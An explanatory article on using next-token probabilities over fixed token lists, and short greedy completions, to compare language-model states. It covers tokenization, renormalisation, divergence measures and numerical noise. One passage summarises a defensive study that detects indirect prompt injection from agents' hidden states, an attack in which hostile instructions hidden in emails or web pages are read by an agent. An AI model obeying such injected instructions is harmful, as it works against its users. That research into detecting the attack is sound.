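# Next-token probabilities over a fixed set of tokens, and greedy completions, as readouts of a language model's state

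## What is a readout of a language model's state?

A readout is a fixed way of turning a language model in a given state into numbers or text that a researcher can compare with those from another model, or from the same model in another state. A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to each fragment that could come next, from a fixed list of fragments called tokens. Chatbots write replies by repeating this calculation and adding one token each time. To describe a model's behavior compactly, a researcher can run a single step and record some of the probabilities, often for a few hundred tokens chosen in advance. The researcher can also let the model continue for a few words, always taking the most probable token, and keep the text.

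The practice has no single name or protocol. People who try to identify the model behind a commercial service use one version of it, and people who score multiple-choice tests use another, but the underlying arithmetic is the same.

### From text to probabilities

The fragments, called tokens, are words, parts of words, punctuation marks or single bytes. *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) defines a tokenizer as a finite vocabulary of tokens, an encoder that cuts text into tokens, and a decoder that restores the original text exactly. Developers usually build the vocabulary from statistics of their own training data, so two models trained separately rarely share a vocabulary, and a word that is one token for one model may be two for another.

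The network passes the tokens through a stack of layers, several dozen in a typical large model. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, for every position in the text. A mechanism called attention lets the hidden state at one position draw on earlier positions but not later ones. The last position can therefore carry information from the whole text, and the network predicts the next token using only that position's hidden state after the final layer, written h.

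A large table of learned numbers, the unembedding matrix W, turns h into scores. It has one row, w_i, for each token i in the vocabulary. In the small model that *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) describes, each row holds 768 numbers and there are 50,257 rows, some 38.6 million entries in all. (The network normalises the hidden state just before this step; h here means the normalised vector.) The dot product of w_i and h is the logit of token i, a raw score that can be positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

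p_i = exp(w_i·h) / Σ_j exp(w_j·h)

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes them add up to one. The full set of p_i is the next-token distribution.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through an example in which a customer-service model has four possible next tokens and its final hidden state is h = (1.0, 0.5). The row for "look up order" is (2.0, 1.0), so its logit is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The logits for "escalate case", "ask to clarify" and "deny request" are 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The 1.35 includes a learned constant of 0.1, which some models add to the dot product. The exponentials of the four logits are 12.182, 3.857, 2.718 and 0.368. Dividing each by their sum, 19.125, gives probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019.

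Each probability depends on all the logits because the probabilities share a denominator. If one token's logit rises and the others stay the same, every other token's probability falls. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on their own logits, since the denominator cancels and log(p_i / p_j) equals the difference between the two logits. Some readouts therefore record only such differences.

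Chijiwa and colleagues define the probability of a next token as the total probability of all texts that begin with the context followed by that token, divided by the total probability of all texts that begin with the context. This number sums over every continuation that starts with that token, sensible or not, so it doesn't show how the probability is divided among them.

### Greedy decoding and sampling

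To produce text, a separate procedure called the decoder picks a token from the distribution and appends it to the context. The network then computes a new distribution, and the cycle repeats. A sampling decoder picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, so in the example above it would pick "escalate case" about one time in five. Users can adjust the randomness with a temperature T, which divides all the logits before the softmax. In the example, the leading token's probability rises from 0.637 to 0.869 at T = 0.5 and falls to 0.453 at T = 2. As T approaches 0, the top token's probability approaches 1.

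Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token instead of sampling one, and the resulting text is the greedy completion. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 9.5 × 10^93 possible continuations of 20 tokens. The greedy completion is not necessarily the most probable of the possible continuations. For example, if token A has probability 0.6 and ten equally likely successors, while token B has probability 0.4 and one successor that follows it nine times in ten, greedy decoding starts with A and produces a pair of tokens with joint probability 0.06, even though the best pair starting with B has probability 0.36.

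Greedy text is also known to become confused and repetitive. *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?* (Wolfram, 2023) lists the five most probable next words after "The best thing about AI is its ability to" and shows that GPT-2, a 2019 model, soon produced such text when it always took the top word. This problem matters less for readouts, which usually keep only the first few words.

### Three senses of "state"

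In the broadest sense, a language model's state is whatever determines how it will continue a text. The term can refer to three different things, and researchers can use a readout to study any of them.

One is the weights, the numbers (including W) that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model is in use. A saved set of weights is a checkpoint. Someone asking whether a company has changed its model, or what a round of training did, needs to compare checkpoints on the same text.

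Another is the context, which is all the text in the model's input, including hidden instructions and earlier turns of a conversation. During generation, the software stores two vectors per position at each layer, the key and value that attention uses, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. This store is called the key-value cache. It depends on both the weights and the text, so the same conversation produces different stored numbers in two different models.

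In the narrowest sense, the state is the activations at one position, especially h. For fixed weights, h fully determines the next-token distribution but not what comes after, because at the next step the network also reads the cache, which can hold information from earlier positions that never reached h.

### A readout on one prompt

Suppose a researcher wants to know how one added sentence changes a model's behaviour. The researcher chooses a fixed list of tokens beforehand, called the diagnostic vocabulary, which has only five entries here. The weights are the same in both columns, and the numbers are invented.

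| | "The train was late, so she decided to" | The same prompt, preceded by "She had broken her ankle." |
|---|---|---|
| walk | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| take | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| wait | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| call | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| sleep | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Total on the five tokens | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Greedy completion, eight words | walk home through the park instead of waiting | take a taxi home and rest her ankle |

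The text shows that the top choice has changed. The probabilities also show that "call" rose from 0.08 to 0.29, which can't be seen in the text. The total, or covered mass, is the share of the distribution that falls on the listed tokens. In the left column, the remaining 26 per cent is on other tokens, and the readout doesn't show which ones. If two such columns differ by more than numerical noise, the two states must differ, since the procedure was the same. If the columns agree, the states may still differ in ways that don't affect the probabilities of these five tokens after this prompt.

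In real examples, unlike the invented one, the probabilities at a single step can understate how likely a word is, because the word may come after another token. *Exploring Next Token Prediction in Theory of Mind (ToM) Tasks* (2025), a comparison of the older models GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, lists the top five tokens at successive steps for one prompt. At the first step "wooden" has 0.8147, "hotel" 0.0681 and "des", presumably the start of "desk", 0.0382. That step alone suggests a probability of about four per cent for a desk. But after "wooden", "des" has 0.9684, so the model gives "wooden des…" a joint probability of about 0.79, and a desk was already the most likely object at the first step.

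Researchers have built readouts of very different sizes on this pattern. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) uses one of the smallest. For each of 192 short passages and 41 open-weight models, it records the log-probability of the place where an object started ("box") minus that of the place where it ended up ("basket"). *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) ranks tokens by their probability after the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In Google's Gemma models, "God", "Pizza" and "Chocolate" rank near the top before the models are trained to follow instructions but not after, though many of the lists also contain many uninformative tokens such as "The" and "A". A readout can also cover whole answers. In *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, Eliasof (2026) scores each option of a multiple-choice question by the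 average log-probability of its tokens, and calls the results "behavioral readouts" to distinguish them from his measurements of hidden states.

### Why people use them

The simplest reason to use next-token probabilities is that they take less computation than a written answer. A next-token distribution takes one forward pass (one run of the text through the model's layers), while a written answer takes a pass for every token. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored commercial models with the prompt "x" and a one-token reply. They put the cost of hourly checks on one model at $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two methods that need more text.

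The probabilities also vary continuously, so they show a shift before it is large enough for one token to overtake another and change the written reply. They are sometimes available through an API, which lets other people's programs query a company's model. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, returned log-probabilities. But those endpoints returned them for only the 5 to 20 most likely tokens, so tracking a fixed list of several hundred tokens requires the weights.

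Repeatability is a more limited advantage. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the forward pass and greedy decoding are deterministic when the weights, the text and the numerical conditions are all fixed. Commercial services do not keep the numerical conditions fixed. Computers round when they add, so the order of addition affects the last digits. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that in fast software this order depends on how many requests are being processed together. When Chauvin and colleagues sent "x" to GPT-4.1 repeatedly over two weeks, the log-probabilities varied around stable averages. Averaging several queries handles this variation well enough.

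The same noise can leave greedy text unchanged or alter it abruptly. If two tokens are nearly tied, a difference in the last digit can change which one is chosen, and everything after it may change too. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports one prompt for which Qwen3-8B's output in a batch of 8 identical requests diverged at token 58 from its output when run alone; in three other batch arrangements the text stayed the same. Changing the number format is more disruptive. Du and Khan (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran six models in two common 16-bit formats on identical hardware and got different greedy outputs for 49 to 100 per cent of prompts, depending on the model and the test. An eight-word completion has far fewer points where a swap can occur than a long answer, but a researcher who finds that two completions differ still has to rule out rounding before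 concluding that the models differ.

### Behaviour and representation

A readout describes what a model does at one position under one prompt. People often want to know what the model represents, such as whether it "knows" that a statement is false or has registered that its user is a child. These questions are about what the network encodes in its hidden states and uses in its computation, and a few output probabilities do not settle them.

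Even as a description of behaviour, the readout is narrow because it depends heavily on the position at which it is taken. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (Kim and No, 2026) examines the first token of replies to mathematics problems, which is usually an opener such as "First" or "Let". In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the top-ranked opener had an average probability of 0.653 and the twentieth about 0.000013. When forced to begin with the twentieth, the model still solved 85.41 per cent of the problems, compared with 87.69 per cent when it began with the top-ranked opener. The first-token distribution reflected a habit of phrasing and had almost nothing to do with whether the model could solve the problem.

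A network can also hold information that doesn't reach its answer. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, testing each model before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Probes, which are small classifiers trained on the hidden states, distinguished the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. A researcher with only the answer probabilities would have concluded that the models could not tell the difference. The answers may be worse partly because they come from the last position, so whatever the network has computed about the text must first get there, in many cases through the question that follows the text.

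Conversely, finding a property in the hidden states with a probe does not show that the model uses it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) illustrates this with earlier work by Elazar and colleagues, who located the direction in the hidden states that carried a property, deleted it, and measured how much worse the model performed. *Use and usability* (2026), a survey of how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word "representation", therefore urges computer scientists to specify which notion they mean. Testing whether a property is encoded and testing whether it is used require different experiments, and both need access to the hidden states, which a list of output probabilities does not provide.

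## How is a readout built from a few hundred tokens?

Suppose a researcher wants to compare the moods that two models attribute to the same short stories. The researcher writes down several hundred mood words, keeps those that both models treat as a single token, groups the variants of each word, and fixes the list before running either model. Each prompt has to end where a mood word would naturally follow, as in "The overall mood of this story is". The researcher runs each model once on each prompt, stores the log-probability of every listed token along with the covered mass, and calculates how far apart the two sets of numbers are.

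Recording three hundred probabilities from a forward pass takes no more computation than recording two, but many published readouts use only two words or letters. The same steps apply to those readouts, and most of the same errors can occur.

### Finding words that every model has as one token

A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so a word that is split into two tokens has no single probability to read. If a tokenizer splits "gloomy" into "glo" and "omy", the researcher can read only the probability of "glo", which also begins "globe" and "glory". Multiplying that by the probability of "omy" after "glo" gives the probability of "gloomy", but this takes another forward pass for each split word, which the researcher can avoid by dropping those words.

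To find out which words two models share, the researcher has to compare the text of the tokens, because each tokenizer numbers its tokens arbitrarily. Token 5,000 may be "walk" in one model and part of a Russian word in another. Within a single model, it is safer to match tokens by number because two different tokens can look the same when printed, as Vera Zúñiga (2026) points out in *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token*. Matching by text can also go wrong because of leading spaces, characters outside the basic English set, and tokens that decode to nothing.

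A list can shrink drastically if every entry must be a single token in every model. Vera Zúñiga started with 4,090 candidate strings: the 2,000 most frequent words in a sample of the Pile, a public training corpus, each with and without a leading space, plus the printable keyboard characters and some whitespace. Of these, 3,471 were single tokens in all of the first twelve models, and 3,355 in a wider set of nineteen. Adding one model with a vocabulary of 30,000 mostly non-Latin tokens cut the 3,471 to 152. The least typical model in a comparison therefore largely determines which words are available, and a list of a few hundred English mood words might have none left. Vera Zúñiga suggests using a separate list for each pair of models, or working with bytes, but tests neither.

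(The strings in this study are inputs. The study feeds each model a string twice in a row and records which token it ranks highest next, and by what margin. The matching problem is the same as for a list of outputs.)

### Grouping variants and fixing the list

Most tokenizers have separate tokens for "high", "High" and "HIGH", and for each of these with a space in front. Which variant is most probable depends on trivial features of the prompt, such as whether it ends mid-sentence or at the start of a reply. A researcher who records only one variant may therefore measure the effect of these features instead of the model's state.

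The usual remedy is to add the variants up. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, asked models to classify patients as HIGH or LOW risk and defined a family of six tokens for each answer: three capitalisations, each with and without the space. The probability of the answer HIGH is then

q_HIGH = Σ p_v, summed over the six tokens v in the HIGH family.

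*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), a study of models trained to describe other models' activations, instead takes the larger of the two probabilities with and without the space. The sum of the two is at most twice the larger one. Summing is better justified because the variants are mutually exclusive ways of starting the same answer. It can also pick an answer that greedy decoding would not write. For example, two variants at 0.25 each together outweigh a rival token at 0.40, but greedy decoding would choose the rival.

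Ignoring capitalization wrongly merges "May" with "may" and "Polish" with "polish". If one word has six single-token variants in a model and its opposite has four, the first has a small advantage. A token's probability also includes that of every longer word that begins with it, so "sad" gets some of the probability of "sadness" in a model that writes "sadness" as "sad" plus "ness". This last problem is worst with numbers. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026), models give a total score from 0 to 24. The paper's intended rule multiplies the probability of each number by the probability that no further digit follows, so that the probability of "1" does not include cases in which the model goes on to write "12".

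The researcher should fix the list before looking at any results. Among three hundred tokens, some will have different probabilities in any two models for reasons unrelated to mood, so a researcher who chooses the tokens afterwards can always find a difference. Vera Zúñiga guarded against this by recording, before she loaded any model, a hash of the list, which is a short code that would change if anyone altered the file.

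### Writing prompts that lead to the listed words

The prompt has to make the listed tokens plausible as the next token. In the clinical study, Liu and colleagues did this by telling each of four open-weight models to reply with exactly one word, HIGH or LOW. They gave the models short descriptions based on the records of 768 women in a public diabetes dataset. They used 180 combinations of model and prompt wording per patient, for a total of 138,240 forward passes. Each pass gave one value of q_HIGH and one of q_LOW.

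Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, also used punctuation. They studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. To find out how a model interprets its input, they inserted a question at the start of its private reasoning for each of 128 pairs of statements, with a statement such as "prompt-injection risk is present" labelled A and its negation labelled B. The inserted text ends with the word "Choice", a colon and an opening square bracket, after which little except a letter makes sense.

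Models tend to favour one letter or position regardless of content, so Dong and colleagues asked every question twice, with the statements swapped the second time. They scored a statement by averaging the probability of A when it was labelled A and the probability of B when it was labelled B. Suppose a model favours neither statement but always puts 0.8 on A and 0.2 on B. The score is then (0.8 + 0.2)/2 = 0.5, which correctly shows no preference, whereas the first order alone would have given 0.8.

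A third way is to end the prompt just before the answer, so that the next word gives it. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) tests whether training on invented documents leaves a model confused about what exists. One of its prompts is "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is", and the paper compares the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word. It averages over several phrasings and several sets of background instructions so that a quirk of one sentence doesn't decide the result.

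### Covered mass and renormalisation

Write C for the covered mass, the sum of the probabilities of all the listed tokens. Dividing each listed probability by C gives numbers that add up to one:

r_i = p_i / C

Renormalisation divides each listed token's probability by the list's total probability. The result is the token's probability given that the next token is on the list. In the clinical study, the renormalised score is q_HIGH / (q_HIGH + q_LOW).

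When C is close to one, the conditional question is almost the same as the unconditional one. In the clinical study, C averaged at least 0.999 for every model and was at least 0.98 in every pass, so almost no probability lay outside the two families. Results varied more between models in the prompt-injection study, where Dong and colleagues checked P(A) + P(B) across all their questions for eight models. In seven of them, the two letters had nearly all the probability. For the very large Kimi-K3, for instance, the sum averaged 0.990 and exceeded 0.95 on 99.1 per cent of questions. For the smallest model, Qwen3.5-2B, the sum averaged 0.924, was about 0.825 or lower on one question in twenty, and exceeded 0.95 on only 35.2 per cent.

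Even an average gap of under eight per cent can matter, because the score in this study uses the raw probabilities of A and B, so it falls whenever probability goes to other tokens, whatever the model's preference between the statements. The readout also worked worst on Qwen3.5-2B. The researchers measured how well each score separated cases with a hidden attack from cases without one using AUROC, the chance that a random case with an attack scores above a random case without one (0.5 is guessing). The best statement reached between 0.837 and 0.947 in the other seven models but only 0.753 in this one, although a probe on the same model's hidden states reached 0.979. Dong and colleagues leave open whether the readout did worse here because probability went to other tokens or because so small a model understands the statements poorly.

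Without an instruction to choose, the covered mass can be far lower. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) gave models sentences about drawing a marble from a bag of, for example, 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and added up the probabilities of four variants of each colour word. Models that had not been trained to follow instructions put a combined 0.30 to 0.54 on the two colours, presumably because a sentence about a marble can continue in many ways. Versions of the same models that had been trained to follow instructions put 0.54 to 1.00 on them. Lovering and colleagues consider a covered mass of 0.30 too low to show whether the model has understood the task, and one above 0.75 high enough to start interpreting the split. These cut-offs are judgements. The covered mass also depends on the task, and some GPT models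 that covered 1.00 with marbles covered 0.60 or less on short stories about events such as lightning striking trees.

Renormalising throws C away, and C may be the whole difference between two states. Take three listed tokens and call everything else the remainder:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| State B | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.90 |

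The listed tokens have a total probability of 0.50 in state A and 0.10 in state B. Dividing each token's probability by the total for its state gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 in both, so the renormalised readout is identical even though the model is five times less likely to use any of these words in state B. If the tokens are mood words, that drop could mean that the added context has turned the model's reply away from mood.

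The readout also depends on how the probabilities are renormalised. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) divides by the sum, as above, and criticises earlier work that applied the softmax function to the probabilities instead. The exponentials of small probabilities are all close to one, so softmax gives a nearly uniform result. For state B, it gives 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 instead of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which almost removes a threefold preference.

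Renormalising makes a model's probabilities easier to compare with the answers people give when they fill in a missing word, because the shares of those answers add up to one and the model's probabilities for them do not. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) finds that words supplied by three people in four had model probabilities of around 0.25. After renormalising over the words, the model probabilities were still too low for most of them, but may have been slightly too high for the words that people agreed on most. Renormalising also suits a decision between two options, where the probability of any other token is irrelevant. *From Generation to Scoring* (2026) describes an automatic labelling system at LinkedIn that divides the probability of YES by the combined probability of YES and NO, and by default accepts a label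 when the result is at least 0.5. The paper warns that renormalising over two tokens does not calibrate the scores, so a score of 0.8 need not mean that the label is right eight times in ten.

Reporting C with the renormalised shares adds one number per prompt and keeps the information that renormalising alone would discard. Storing the original log-probabilities also helps, because anyone can then regroup or renormalise the tokens without rerunning the model.

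### Measuring how far apart two states are

Let P and Q be the next-token distributions of two model states on the same prompt, over the listed tokens plus one bin for all other tokens. Four measures of the difference between P and Q are common, and they can rank the same changes in opposite orders.

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |p_i − q_i|

Total variation runs from 0 to 1 and is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two states give to any one group of bins. For states A and B it is ½ (0.24 + 0.08 + 0.08 + 0.40) = 0.40. It depends on how much probability moves, so changes in rare tokens barely affect it.

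Kullback–Leibler divergence weights ratios:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ p_i log₂(p_i / q_i)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to Q, in bits, is the average extra length of a message about tokens drawn from P when the code was designed for Q. It depends on the order of the states, and is 0.74 bits from A to B but 0.53 bits from B to A. It grows very large if P gives substantial probability to a token that Q almost rules out, and it is infinite if Q gives that token exactly zero. The softmax function never produces an exact zero, but rounding and incomplete data do, and an ideal distribution used for comparison can contain one. Lovering and colleagues avoided the measure because some options in their problems had a correct probability of zero.

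Jensen–Shannon divergence removes both difficulties by comparing each distribution with their average, M = ½(P + Q):

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric and lies between 0 and 1 bit. For states A and B, the average distribution M is 0.18, 0.06, 0.06 and 0.70. The divergence from A to M is 0.126 bits and from B to M is 0.168 bits. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the mean of the two, about 0.147 bits.

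Log-odds, log(p_i / p_j), compare two tokens, or two families of tokens, within one state. They can change by any amount from one state to another. Because the softmax denominator cancels, log-odds do not reflect covered mass. For example, the log-odds of any two listed tokens are the same in states A and B.

In a second pair of states, C and D, one listed token has a probability of 0.60 in both. Another listed token is a hundred times more likely in D than in C, at 0.01 rather than 0.0001. The remainder is 0.3999 in C and 0.39 in D.

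| | From A to B | From C to D |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.40 | 0.0099 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence (bits) | 0.147 | 0.005 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence, forwards (bits) | 0.74 | 0.014 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence, backwards (bits) | 0.53 | 0.052 |
| Change in log-odds, second listed token against first (natural log) | 0 | 4.6 |

A researcher looking for early signs of a rare behaviour would want the log-odds, since the rise from C to D is small by every other measure. However, a hundredfold change at one in a billion shifts the log-odds as much as a hundredfold change at one in a hundred, although the first may have no effect on anything the model writes.

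Log-odds also show shifts that are hard to see in a probability close to 0 or 1. When Liu and colleagues added a sentence saying that a missed diabetes case is as bad as a false alarm, all four models moved towards LOW. The median change in log-odds was between −0.25 and −1.125. A change of −1.125 cuts the odds of HIGH to about a third, whatever the starting probability. The probability of HIGH would fall from 0.5 to about 0.25, but from 0.999 only to about 0.997.

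The remainder bin makes every distance except log-odds a cautious estimate. Putting thousands of tokens into one bin can hide differences among them but can't create any. Between A and B, the true total variation over the full vocabulary could be anywhere from 0.40, if the remainder keeps the same proportions or at least no token in it becomes less likely, to 0.90, if the two remainders have no tokens in common. Kullback–Leibler divergence also splits neatly into a part for covered mass and a part for the split within the list:

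KL(P‖Q) = KL(C_P‖C_Q) + C_P × KL(r_P‖r_Q)

The first term compares only two bins, listed and unlisted, and the second compares the renormalised shares. For A and B, the first term is the full 0.74 bits and the second is zero, so they differ only in how they split probability between the two bins.

None of the four measures accounts for meaning, so moving 0.2 of probability from "happy" to "glad" counts as much as moving it from "happy" to "sad". If the tokens have a natural order, as numbers do, Wasserstein distance works better because it multiplies the probability moved by the distance it must move. For unordered words, the researcher can group near-synonyms before measuring, but must then also judge which words belong together.

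With many prompts, the researcher should calculate the distance for each prompt and then average the distances. If one story becomes happier and another sadder by the same amount, averaging the probabilities first would cancel the two changes.

### Checking the distance against noise

Interpreting the distance between two readouts requires knowing how much readouts of the same state can differ. Vera Zúñiga found that grouping the inputs differently changed none of 18,254 top-ranked tokens in 32-bit arithmetic, but 163 of 3,683 in a common 16-bit format. Switching the same weights from 32-bit to the 16-bit format changed the top-ranked token for about 2 per cent of strings in one model and 80 per cent in another. For Pythia-410M, a small open research model, outputs in the two formats matched on 71 per cent of the strings that the model didn't simply repeat, while its outputs matched those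 of a sibling trained on a deduplicated version of the corpus on 64 per cent. The difference in training therefore had only a slightly larger effect than rounding.

Leaving out near-ties did not help. When Vera Zúñiga kept only strings where the top token had a clear lead, the two formats agreed 99.83 per cent of the time and the two siblings 99.81 per cent. The near-ties had produced both the noise between formats and the signal that distinguished the siblings. A readout that stores probabilities is less affected by near-ties, because rounding changes the probabilities only slightly.

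In the same study, one measure of the distance between models mainly reflected how many strings each model repeated. Vera Zúñiga had planned to compare models by the set of strings that each would go on repeating, counting the strings that were in only one of the two sets. That count equals the combined size of the sets minus twice their overlap. Because most of the sets were small, the count depended mainly on their sizes, and its correlation with the combined size was 0.91 across 66 pairs of models. One small RWKV model was 69 strings away from an unrelated Pythia model but 412 away from a larger RWKV model. Comparing the models' next tokens on each string that they did not repeat removed the problem. With this comparison, ten of the twelve models had a nearest neighbour from their own family, where chance would have given fewer than two.

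### When an API returns only the top tokens

Everything so far assumes access to the whole distribution. Commercial APIs usually return probabilities for only the 5 to 20 most likely tokens, so a token on the researcher's list is missing whenever it ranks below the limit. With a limit of 20, a mood word that ranks eighth in one state and thirtieth in another will appear only in the first record.

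A missing token can't be more probable than the lowest-ranked token returned, so the record still gives an upper bound on its probability. This is often enough for total variation. Kim and No found that the first-ranked opening token of a mathematics answer was between about a thousand and ten million times as probable as the twentieth, so any single token below that cut-off can shift little probability. Log-odds also need a lower bound, which the record doesn't give, and the missing token could have a probability of one in ten thousand or one in a trillion. Log-odds would be best at picking up early movement in rare words, but those are the words most likely to be missing.

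In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) had seven models play a game in which each player takes between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared pool. They received only the top five log-probabilities per position, so part of the distribution could be missing. Some models write 23 as "2" and then "3", so the researchers multiplied the probabilities from the two positions, and counted "2" as the number two only if the reply ended there. They flagged every condition in which the visible probabilities of valid answers added up to less than 0.90, left it out of any analysis that needed the full distribution, and never filled in missing values. This is honest, but it keeps only the conditions in which the models were most decided, because a model that spreads its probability over ten numbers fails the 0.90 threshold.

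*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), which has models answer survey questions, instead assigns probabilities to the missing options. It keeps the valid answer letters among the top 20 tokens. It then divides the probability left over by those 20 tokens equally among the missing options, up to a cap, and renormalises everything. If no option has a usable probability, it assigns all of them equal probabilities, so a model that failed to answer is recorded as having no preference.

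A narrower list avoids much of this trouble. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that each letter from A to J is a single token in all its main tokenizers, and a prompt that asks for a letter usually puts the likely letters near the top of the next-token ranking. The study keeps both the model's raw confidence in its chosen letter and that confidence renormalised over the letters the API returned.

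### What a word list takes for granted

Any list assumes that its words stand for the property and that the choice among equally suitable words makes little difference. The second assumption is easy to test with answer codes, which have no meaning of their own. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to answer by the probabilities of uppercase letters, then changed only the codes at test time on Belebele, a reading-comprehension test. The model got 76.1 per cent right with uppercase letters, 72.3 with number words, 67.4 with lowercase letters and 59.3 with symbols. Some of the drop reflects the training on uppercase letters, but a separate model trained on lowercase letters still reached only 69.2 per cent.

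When a readout compares words with meanings, the result can depend on which words are chosen. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, gave Pythia-410M strings of repeated letters, changed how many were B and how many C, and measured how far this moved the model's preference between "various" and "successful", two unrelated words that were not correct answers. They repeated this with six other pairs, including yes/no, true/false and cat/dog. The average size of the effect ranged from 0.72 to 2.08 logits across pairs. The components that seemed responsible also varied. Switching off those identified with "various" and "successful" removed 77 per cent of the effect on yes/no but only 38 per cent of the effect on cat/dog. If the researchers had used only one pair, they could have mistaken an effect of those two words for part of how the model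 counts letters.

A word's general frequency is a simpler source of error. A model may give "happy" more probability than "melancholy" after almost any prompt because "happy" is the more common word. Comparing two states on the same prompts and the same list removes much of this error, because word frequency affects both results. Montero-Porras and colleagues showed models a prompt with a number already filled in as the default choice, then subtracted the probability that number received in a version with no default. Even so, the same model's answers could shift strongly toward the default under one wording of the accompanying sentence and hardly at all under another.

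Covered mass can be high even when the words are the wrong ones. In the clinical study it was high because the prompt demanded HIGH or LOW, and a model that follows such an instruction will choose one of the two however little it has to go on. To test whether the choice reflected a weighing of risks, Liu and colleagues told the models how many times worse one error was than the other. Raising this ratio from 2 to 20 should raise the log-odds of HIGH when the worse error is a missed case, and lower them when it is a false alarm. They tried four models with three phrasings of the same sentence, and the log-odds moved in the right direction for both errors in only two of the twelve combinations. Those were the two larger models with the original phrasing, and both failed when the sentence was paraphrased. Probes could tell from the hidden states of all four models which error the prompt had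 called worse, so the information had reached the network. The log-odds measured the models' answers precisely, but in most of the combinations those answers did not follow what the prompt said about the errors.

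## Do the probabilities agree with what the model writes?

The full next-token distribution always agrees with the first token of a greedy completion, because greedy decoding picks the most probable token in the whole vocabulary. Disagreements arise because most readouts cover only a list of tokens, add together the probabilities of some of those tokens, or treat the first token of the reply as the answer when the answer comes later.

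### What each record misses

Suppose one state gives "yes" a probability of 0.501 and "no" 0.499, and another gives the reverse. The total variation distance between the two distributions is ½ (0.002 + 0.002) = 0.002, which rounding alone could produce. But greedy decoding produces "yes" in the first state and "no" in the second, so someone who compared only the texts would think the states were opposites.

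Suppose the same token is the most likely in two states, with a probability of 0.9 in the first and 0.4 in the second. The total variation distance between the two distributions is at least 0.5, but the greedy completion starts with that token in both states. If the most likely tokens also match at every later step, the completions are identical. Sampling would show the difference, because about six in ten replies would start with a different token in the second state, compared with one in ten in the first.

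Unlike a list of probabilities over fixed tokens, a completion can contain any token in the vocabulary, so it can reveal a refusal that the researcher did not think to list. It also runs for several tokens, so it shows what followed an ambiguous first token.

A greedy completion is only one of many texts the model could write, and not necessarily the most probable one. If the top token has a probability of 0.7 at each of eight steps, the whole completion has a probability of 0.7⁸, or about 0.06, so about 94 in 100 sampled replies would differ from it.

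Long greedy completions also tend to loop, because greedy decoding never picks a less probable token that would end the repetition. If the probability of repeating a sentence is 0.6 each time it ends, greedy decoding repeats it indefinitely, while only about 8 per cent of sampled texts would repeat it five times in a row.

The choice of decoder matters when repetition is itself a finding. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) damaged five small models by setting some of their weights to zero, then had them write up to 80 tokens greedily. Another model checked the outputs for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. It found repetition loops in 43.4 per cent of the models' outputs but only 10.9 per cent of texts by people, most of whom had aphasia. Part of that gap may come from the decoder. When Roll and colleagues repeated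 some runs with sampling and a repetition penalty, their main result, a contrast between damage to two kinds of component, held up, but they report that the symptoms involving repetition depended on the decoder.

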